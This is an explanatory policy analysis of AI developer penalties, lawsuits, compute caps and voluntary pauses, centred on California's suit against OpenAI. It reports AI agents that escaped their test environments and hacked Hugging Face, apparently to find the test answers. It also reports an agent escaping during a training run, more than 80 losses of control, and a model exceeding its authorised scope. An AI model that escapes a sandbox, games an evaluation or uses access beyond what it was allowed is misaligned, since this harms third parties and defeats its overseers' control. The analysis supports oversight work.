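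The EU can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the Commission may never impose the maximum of 3% of turnover. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million.

No developer appears to have paid a fine under any of these laws by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how strict the authorities will be, because the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026 and the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

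### Minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue is the best documented, because the company reported it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The quarter had 92 days, so

$16.96 billion ÷ 92 = $184 million a day

$184 million ÷ 1,440 minutes = $128,000 a minute

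$1 million ÷ $128,000 = 7.8 minutes

A $3 million fine equals about 23 minutes of revenue. Even the $10 million fine that California dropped would have been only 78 minutes.

OpenAI, which is still private, took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). That is about $75,000 a minute, so $1 million is 13 minutes of revenue and $3 million is 40 minutes. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so these figures don't show exactly how much larger Anthropic's revenue is.

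The EU fine is harder to express this way because it depends on the previous year's turnover. For a company with steady revenue, 3% of annual turnover is 11 days of revenue. But Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The largest fine the Commission could have imposed on it in 2026 was therefore $138 million, which Anthropic took in about every 18 hours by the third quarter.

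The maximum fine will partly catch up with revenue in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 turnover. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be $50.2 billion and the maximum fine will be about $1.5 billion, or eight days of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A fine based on the previous year's turnover is weakest against the fastest-growing developers, which may also have the most to gain from a shortcut.

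Revenue shows the scale of these companies, but it isn't profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. A company with losses can still easily pay a $1 million fine if investors keep funding it.

### Gains that the fines could deter

A fine deters a risk-neutral developer only if the gain from a violation is smaller than the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment. The table applies this condition to Anthropic's figures, assuming the maximum fine for a single violation.

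| Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred at a 10% chance of punishment | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (all three states, first violation) | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $138 million (EU, 2026) | $13.8 million | $69 million | $138 million |
| $1.5 billion (EU, 2027, estimated) | $150 million | $750 million | $1.5 billion |

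Nobody outside a developer knows how much it gains from a real shortcut, so any gain compared with these numbers is an assumption. Suppose skipping some tests lets Anthropic launch a model a week earlier, and the model raises revenue by 5% that week. Anthropic earns about $1.3 billion a week, so the gain is about $65 million, before subtracting the cost of computing power for the extra customers.

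The state fines can't deter that shortcut even if punishment is certain. The EU fine would have needed a 47% chance of punishment in 2026, but would need only about 4% in 2027. If the shortcut were worth $400 million, as in the earlier example of a developer that skips two months of tests, the maximum EU fine for 2026 would be too small at any detection rate, and the 2027 fine would need a 27% chance of punishment.

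State fines apply to each violation, so the total could be higher if a developer that skips a test also publishes a false statement about it and then fails to report the resulting incident. But to deter the $65 million shortcut, California would have to prove 65 violations if punishment were certain, or about 650 if the chance of punishment were 10%.

A $1 million fine is much better suited to enforcing paperwork. If writing and filing an incident report costs $50,000 in staff time, a 5% chance of a $1 million fine is enough to make the developer file it. This works only if the staff time is the developer's main reason not to file. A developer that expects to lose a large customer over the report gains much more than $50,000 by staying silent.

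### How violations come to light

These laws depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

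The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly may never have to report anything. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only when it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its safety controls, and a third covers harm from a catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and copies some files might fit none of these.

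OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal shows the effect of this definition. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the breach 29 days after its own security team had written it up, nearly twice as long as SB 53 allows. But nobody was injured, so SB 53 may not have required a report. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report to California, not Australia.

Audits can find problems that a developer has missed or concealed. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit. The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, but an evaluation of the finished model might miss a shortcut taken during training, when safeguards were weaker. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors could underreport problems, as auditors of polluting plants did in Gujarat.

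Embedded evaluators are outsiders who watch a developer's tests from inside the company. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four independent organisations would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). This arrangement resembles a permanent guard, which the research on police suggests would deter shortcuts best. But evaluators who arrive when a model is nearly ready for release will miss experiments on models that the company never plans to release. SB 53 doesn't require embedded evaluators, so a developer could also limit what they see.

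Employees know about these experiments, and SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. These employees can sue the developer over retaliation and ask a court to stop it quickly, whereas only the attorney general can sue over the law's other requirements. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the computers and notices that nobody is watching a test may not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protection, though outside specialists do some of the safety testing.

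Legal protection doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning. The two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring before July wrote to their own executives, who prioritized the release date. If they had written to the state, it would have needed staff who could judge whether the complaint was serious.

New York's complaint portal gives people another way to alert the state. Users could report a released model that does something dangerous, and a company could report an AI agent's attack on its systems. But most people outside a developer can't see its internal tests, and those who notice an attack may not know which company's model was responsible. A portal that anyone can use may also collect many complaints about rude or inaccurate chatbots, which would take time to sort.

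### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 without needing a whistleblower. It compared OpenAI's published safety framework with the protections OpenAI had apparently put in place for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI denied the violation, saying the protections applied only to models that could work alone for long periods. By early December, California had announced no finding or penalty, so the claim remains an allegation.

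If the state did prove one violation, the maximum fine would equal 13 minutes of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Even a slight improvement in OpenAI's position in AI coding could be worth more than that. A judgment that OpenAI had broken its own safety promise might worry the company more than the fine.

The state would also have to show that its reading of the framework was right, and OpenAI has admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Developers write their own frameworks, and they have a reason to be vague because a vague promise is harder to break. To make a material change to a framework, they only have to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

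### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software when they escaped from the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators think the models were looking for the answers to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, and the activity inside Hugging Face's systems lasted about two and a half days.

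The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, whose names and contents suggested links to tests of this kind. OpenAI said in August that the main model involved was an internal research model with reduced safeguards. It called the incident a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

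OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on these basic facts, but the facts don't establish that OpenAI broke the law, which California now has to prove.

### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state says OpenAI was meanwhile assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

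According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. At most about a third of the incidents that OpenAI knew about were therefore public. Some of the public incidents came to light because outside researchers found them, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

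A loss of control isn't necessarily a successful attack or a violation of the law, so the 80 incidents can't be used to estimate the chance of punishment. But they show how little outsiders may see without the power to demand records. Even the state has only partial information. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents.

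The complaint also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened.

The suit relies on two laws that are much older than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says these include OpenAI's statements about safety and its agents' access to other people's systems. Public nuisance law covers activities that harm or endanger a whole community. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety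 Failures* (2026).

SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may explain why Bonta chose these laws. If most of the 80 incidents injured nobody, OpenAI may not have had to report them under SB 53. The older laws are broader and let the state seek court orders that change how the company works.

OpenAI says the suit unfairly singles it out. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the state's claim that the company stonewalled. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

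OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents, but that isn't a defence if its own testing was unsafe. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If the state sues only OpenAI, its rivals may conclude that keeping detailed incident records is dangerous, because the number OpenAI gave the state is now the best-known part of the case against it.

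### What the suit could cost OpenAI

The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room to add others. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both of them, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI earned that amount in a little over five minutes in the third quarter. The penalty could be far larger, because the court decides what counts as a violation. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers about safety and counted each customer as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Nobody can know yet which amount is closer, so both the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it are uncertain.

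California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but the gain is very hard to identify. The main model in the July attack was experimental and had no sales of its own. The state could argue that careless testing helped OpenAI launch GPT-6 sooner in September. OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion from the second quarter to the third, but a court would have to decide how much of that came from GPT-6, how much of it depended on the launch date, and how much of the time saved came from unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that it made no profit, because it still loses money.

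The most important remedy may be the injunction the state has requested, which would order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. If the court required OpenAI to add better monitoring before each large test, the equipment and staff might cost little, but the delay could cost much more than a few hundred thousand dollars in penalties. A judge would need expert help to write such an order and check whether OpenAI followed it, and OpenAI could appeal.

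### Lost customers, lawsuits and insurance

A developer that gets caught might lose customers even if it never pays a fine, but OpenAI's sales show no obvious sign of this. The Hugging Face attack became public in mid-July, and OpenAI's revenue for that quarter was nearly 50% higher than in the quarter before. Revenue might have risen even more without the attack, but new models, lower prices and demand for AI agents clearly mattered more to most customers.

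OpenAI's sales then stalled. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. People familiar with the matter blamed this largely on the disappointing launch of its newest model, GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. If they are right, a weak product hurt OpenAI more than a notorious security failure did. The stall also puts more pressure on OpenAI to launch its next models quickly.

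Investors haven't abandoned developers with safety incidents either. OpenAI recently cut the size of its funding round and lowered its target valuation, but the investors quoted in an article about the round were worried about its finances. The round still valued the company at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever after disclosing its own hacking incidents.

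A damaged reputation may hurt a company more with governments, which can investigate it and write new rules. Bonta opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and other developers also appeared likely to escalate. Answering these inquiries takes executives' time, which is scarce in a race, though a company can hire more lawyers.

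People who suffer harm can also sue a developer for ordinary negligence, though not for violating SB 53's safety rules. Compensation for the July attack might be modest, because Hugging Face reported so little damage, but it could be much larger for an attack that shut down a hospital. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. Those cases concern a product that people use every day, so finding victims and linking their injuries to the company is easier than after a failed experiment.

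Insurance can turn the risk of such lawsuits into a yearly cost for the developer. An insurer that wanted to charge careless developers more would, like the state, depend on them to describe incidents that outsiders can't see. But it could refuse to cover a company that wouldn't show its records, without first proving that the company broke a law.

California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying penalties or restitution when the attorney general wins an unfair-competition case. If OpenAI lost the state's suit, it would have to pay those itself, which preserves whatever deterrent effect they have.

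## Limits on compute, deployment and profit for AI developers

Current laws impose fines only after a violation. In June 2026, the US government instead forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Congress had never passed a law for this purpose. Mandiner reported in *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, called it awkward that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities.

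Anthropic presumably lost some sales, but its revenue in the next quarter was higher than in the first half of the year. A fast-growing developer can evidently survive a halt of a few weeks. It is unknown whether this halt made the models any safer.

### How each measure lowers the gain

A compute cap limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model or to do research. For a training run, that number is roughly

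operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity. At 4 × 10^19 operations a second in total, the chips reach 10^25 operations in three days and 10^26, the threshold in several state laws, in 29 days. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause systems trained on more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is ready. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

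If the size of training runs is capped, a developer that skips two months of tests can still start its next run early, but it can't make that run larger than the cap. The head start is therefore worth less, though it may still be worth taking. In the race models, a smaller prize for everyone barely changed behaviour, and scarcer compute could even make AI less safe.

A cap on research compute reduces the gain from faster research more directly. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of a developer's research. If the developer uses the model two months early, it gains two extra months of progress. If a rule limits the model to a quarter of the developer's research, that gain falls to about half a month.

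Approval before deployment stops a developer from selling a model until a regulator is satisfied. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deploying it. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that the department could nationalize a technology it considered too dangerous, which would discourage people from developing better models. If that is right, the bill would reduce the reward for careful developers as well as careless ones.

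The federal government's existing review is voluntary. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may give agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). A developer in a hurry can decline the review, so it does little to reduce the gain from a shortcut.

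Approval for public release also leaves the developer free to use the model internally. To cover part of this gap, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that a developer with a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research.

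With such a wait, testing might hardly delay research. If the tests take six weeks and the wait lasts 60 days, a developer that skips them still can't use the model for this research until day 60, so it gains no time. With a 14-day wait, it would gain four weeks. But the wait doesn't delay sales, so the developer could still earn money by releasing the model early unless release also needed approval.

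Governments can also reward careful developers. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research and recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers. They argue that politicians won't accept rules that seem to hold back only American companies, but that a credit can make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable.

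The credit does more to reduce the gain from skipping tests if the government pays it only after checking that the developer ran them. In the earlier example, a developer gains $400 million by skipping two months of tests. A $100 million credit paid after such a check reduces that gain to $300 million. If the government instead pays every developer in advance and later recaptures the money from those it finds unsafe, a developer with a 10% chance of being caught expects to lose only $10 million. Recapture, like disgorgement, is therefore weak when detection is unlikely. A credit against income tax may also be worth little for now to a company with losses, unless the government pays it in cash.

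Deletion takes away the model itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has used this remedy several times. It alleged that Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had misled its users about facial recognition, and in a 2021 settlement the company agreed to delete the models it had developed with their photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission. Both companies settled, so the FTC never had to prove its case at trial. Neither case involved a general-purpose model worth billions of dollars.

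Deletion can cost a developer far more than it gained from the shortcut, but only if the order comes early. The model in the example earns $200 million a month for a year. If the developer has to delete it after six months, it loses $1.2 billion in future sales, so a one-in-three chance of deletion is enough to deter the shortcut. If the order comes after ten months, the developer loses only $400 million, so the threat deters only if deletion is certain, and if it comes after a year, the developer loses no sales at all.

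Deletion also suits a data violation better than a skipped test. A facial recognition model trained on photos that the company had no right to use is a product of the violation. A developer that skipped a test could argue that it would have built the same model anyway and can run the test now. Its researchers would also remember what they had learned from the model after a deletion.

| Measure | What the developer loses | Does the government have to show a violation? |
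|---|---|---|
| Compute cap for every developer | Larger training runs or faster research | No |
| Compute limit for a dangerous developer | Larger training runs or faster research | No, but it has to find a serious risk |
| Approval before deployment | Sales until the regulator approves | No |
| Wait before internal research use | A head start on the next model | No |
| Tax credit for safety work | Nothing, but careful work pays more | No |
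| Recapture of tax benefits | Earlier tax savings | It has to find the developer unsafe |
| Model deletion | The model's remaining sales | Yes, unless the developer settles |

### New York's RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731 in the Senate), a bill that combines penalties with limits on compute. It would extend the existing RAISE Act. In early November, the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, and still needed the approval of the legislature and the governor.

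The main duties in New York's existing RAISE Act apply to large frontier developers, which the act defines by the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The new bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) says this is meant to include well-funded companies that haven't released a product. A revenue threshold misses a company that uses its models only for its own research, and requiring approval before deployment wouldn't restrict that company either.

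The bill would require developers to report every quarter on their computing resources and how much of their AI research is automated. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in risk or in their ability to automate research. They would also have to assess their risks every 90 days, and state-licensed examiners would check those assessments. According to PYMNTS, the bill also requires an annual outside audit and requires a senior officer to certify the company's filings.

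A state office called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) could limit the compute that a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The existing act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades control. If the new bill keeps that definition, DIGIT could impose a limit when the risk is serious enough, even if the developer had broken no rule.

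The attorney general would have a separate power to ask a court to halt dangerous activities, for instance by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

A developer could avoid a compute limit by making its models safer or by making them look safer. If a company could lose half of its computing power because of an honest assessment, the people who write the assessment will feel pressure to understate the risk, so the limit's effectiveness depends heavily on the examiners. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited access to company information. Examiners with that little access would find it hard to contradict a developer.

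Daily fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones would punish delay much more severely than today's laws do. The existing RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If that rule had covered OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, and the 72 hours had started when the company's security team wrote up the breach, OpenAI would have reported it 26 days late. It would have faced daily fines totaling up to $26 million, instead of a single fine of up to $1 million.

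Launching early could still be profitable. Anthropic might gain an estimated $65 million by skipping tests and launching a week early (see the previous section). A first violation that lasted 30 days would cost at most $30 million, which is less than the gain even if punishment is certain. A later violation of the same length would cost up to $90 million, or about 12 hours of Anthropic's revenue. The chance of punishment would then have to be at least 72% to cancel out the gain.

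The compute limit could be a stronger threat. In the example of a model that earns $200 million a month, a limit that delayed the launch by a month would cost the developer up to $200 million, which equals 200 days of fines for a first violation. The loss would be smaller if some customers bought the model later.

New York may not be able to impose such a limit everywhere. The existing act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which could include a model trained in Texas and sold in Manhattan. But a developer would probably challenge an order that slowed a training run elsewhere. Blocking deployment only in New York would be legally simpler but much weaker, because about 6% of Americans live there and the developer could keep most of the gain.

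### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida has tried to limit AI development through the courts, without a new law. On September 28, 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. While the case continues, the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval.

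In the motion, Florida's attorney general also asks the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state and from misrepresenting how safe it is. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* quotes the motion's statement to OpenAI that the attorney general "is answering your cry for help," a reference to tech leaders' own requests for government action.

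Uthmeier filed the motion in a lawsuit he had brought in June, after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. He sued partly under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Uthmeier argues that, under that law, the attorney general can establish a clear legal right to an injunction just by showing that he is likely to win. That is easier than proving a violation at trial, so a court could impose a limit years before a final judgment.

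But under the law, these injunctions are "effective throughout the state." Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would apply outside Florida (*Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). A developer can easily train its models elsewhere, so even a complete victory for Uthmeier might affect how OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Florida more than how it builds models.

OpenAI had tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back, so the motion is now before a state judge, who hadn't ruled by the end of September. OpenAI's spokesman said the company wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company."

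### What developers have given up voluntarily

OpenAI had already paused some of its training when Florida asked for the injunction. In August, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On September 25, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI said that all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models remained paused.

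OpenAI has also held back a finished product. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions probably cost more than any state fine. If a new model would have raised OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 5%, a two-week delay cost the company about $76 million. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because nobody outside the company knows how long the pauses delayed its products. But the pauses show that a frontier developer can stop some of its most valuable work for weeks and stay in business.

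The pauses don't show that mandatory limits would work. OpenAI chose what to stop and when to restart. It was under intense scrutiny at the time and may have thought that continuing would do it more harm than pausing. The shelved model would have been a risky product to sell in any case. A legal limit would also apply to companies that see no advantage in stopping, and they would have a reason to hide or relabel their work.

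It is also unclear whether the pauses made OpenAI's work much safer. The September escape happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The company had launched GPT-6.2 by the end of November, so whatever it gave up in September didn't keep it out of the market for long.

Anthropic has also slowed only some of its work. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and presented it as an experiment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company also assigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with over 100 more to follow. It still continued its smaller research projects and released two new frontier models in November, as Actualno's *Страх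 от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports.

### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

The most serious technical objection to a compute cap is that researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. If efficiency doubles every h months, a cap of C operations allows a developer to do, after t months, what once required

C × 2^(t/h)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, starts from an earlier estimate that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling about every nine months. At that rate, a developer with a cap of 10^26 operations could, after three years, train a model that would have needed 1.6 × 10^27 operations at the start. To keep capability constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap by about 94% over those three years.

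Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency depends heavily on scale. They could account for an efficiency gain of about 6,930-fold, most of which came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers have a greater advantage when developers use more compute, and progress for small models was far slower than the usual estimates suggest. A strict cap on compute might therefore slow some of the progress that would otherwise make the cap obsolete.

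This is only a partial answer, because the data end in 2023, before AI systems began to do much of the research. A cap on training compute also doesn't cover the compute that a finished model uses to work through a problem. A regulator could update the cap every year and limit automated research as well, as New York's bill would allow. But a cap that Congress wrote into law and didn't update could become almost useless within a few years.

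Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. If a model passed one without a matching improvement in safety, a regulator could block its training or deployment. Better algorithms don't weaken this kind of limit, though it is harder to apply in advance. A regulator can estimate from a developer's plans how many operations a training run will use, but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until it exists. Even then, tests may be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with biological risk.

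### Work that moves abroad

Developers could also move training to a country without a cap. American controls on chip exports show how difficult this would be to prevent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese companies that couldn't buy restricted chips could still rent computing power on them in overseas data centres, and that the Commerce Department issued a rule to address this only on November 16, 2026.

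Enforcement against individual companies has been slow too. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The government didn't put Megaspeed on its export blacklist until late November 2026, by which time a frontier developer could have trained a new model.

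An American developer would find it harder to evade limits on compute than a Chinese customer of Megaspeed would, because its staff, investors and many of its customers are in the US. A law could cap the compute used by the company and its affiliates anywhere in the world, and punish its executives at home if it exceeded the cap. But the cap wouldn't limit a foreign rival. If customers and investors moved to that rival, the cap would reduce American developers' gains from shortcuts but increase the gains of a company the US government can't regulate.

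Casar wants to pair a pause with a verifiable treaty with China. He also argues that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so a pause in American frontier development would slow China as well, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. That may be true of companies that mainly imitate American models, but it would be less true of a Chinese developer that had caught up. A long pause would give more of them time to catch up.

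### Rivals that gain from a limit

A limit on one company helps its competitors, as the cap on Wells Fargo helped JPMorgan Chase. If officials impose limits on whichever company discloses the most incidents, developers will disclose less, and a less careful rival could take the lead.

Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that policies shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious developers or countries. The obvious way to avoid this is to apply a general limit to every frontier developer and reserve limits on a single company for proven violations or urgent risks, though even a general limit affects developers unequally. Capping everyone's training compute at the same level restricts a developer with a million chips more than one with 100,000, and a smaller company may see the cap as its best chance to catch up.

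### Checking that developers obey a cap

A regulator still has to detect violations of a cap, but the evidence it needs is the number of operations a developer used. That number is a matter of fact, so establishing it doesn't require the kind of judgment that is partly involved in deciding whether a developer tested a model well enough.

The chips are hard to hide because 100,000 of them need more than 100 megawatts of power, including cooling, and the developer has to buy or rent them from a few suppliers. Nvidia recently announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

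It is much easier to misreport what the chips are doing. A developer could describe one long training run as several short ones, or label capability research as safety work. Inspectors would have to compare the developer's account with records from the machines, and the developer might resist, arguing that these records reveal its most valuable secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways governments could check compliance with such rules without learning those secrets. Some rely on security features in the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Using several approaches would make it harder for a developer to defeat them all. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices, so governments couldn't fully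 enforce a treaty that depended on them today.

A domestic regulator doesn't have to wait for this technology. It can enter data centres, demand electricity bills and question employees under oath, which no country would easily let a foreign inspector do. New York's bill relies mainly on company reports and licensed examiners. These may be enough to detect a training run far above the limit, but probably not a small research project hidden among thousands of legitimate ones.

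### The dispute over pacing AI development

Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond. He called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he urged developers to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

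The second part of Amodei's essay, published on November 30, makes more specific proposals. Besides the waiting period and capability thresholds, he wants developers to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, and to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Under his proposal, regulators could block a launch, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. He still opposes a complete pause in AI development, because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first and thinks careful companies can build it safely.

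Anthropic's lobbying had been more cautious. In October, news emerged that the company was promoting a draft federal bill that would let a judge suspend a model only at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden certain state laws, whereas Amodei's November essay says states should be free to adopt stricter ones.

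In October, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that after the November essay, he praised Amodei's ideas but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation. Anthropic could easily disprove that prediction by supporting a bill that contains what the essay describes.

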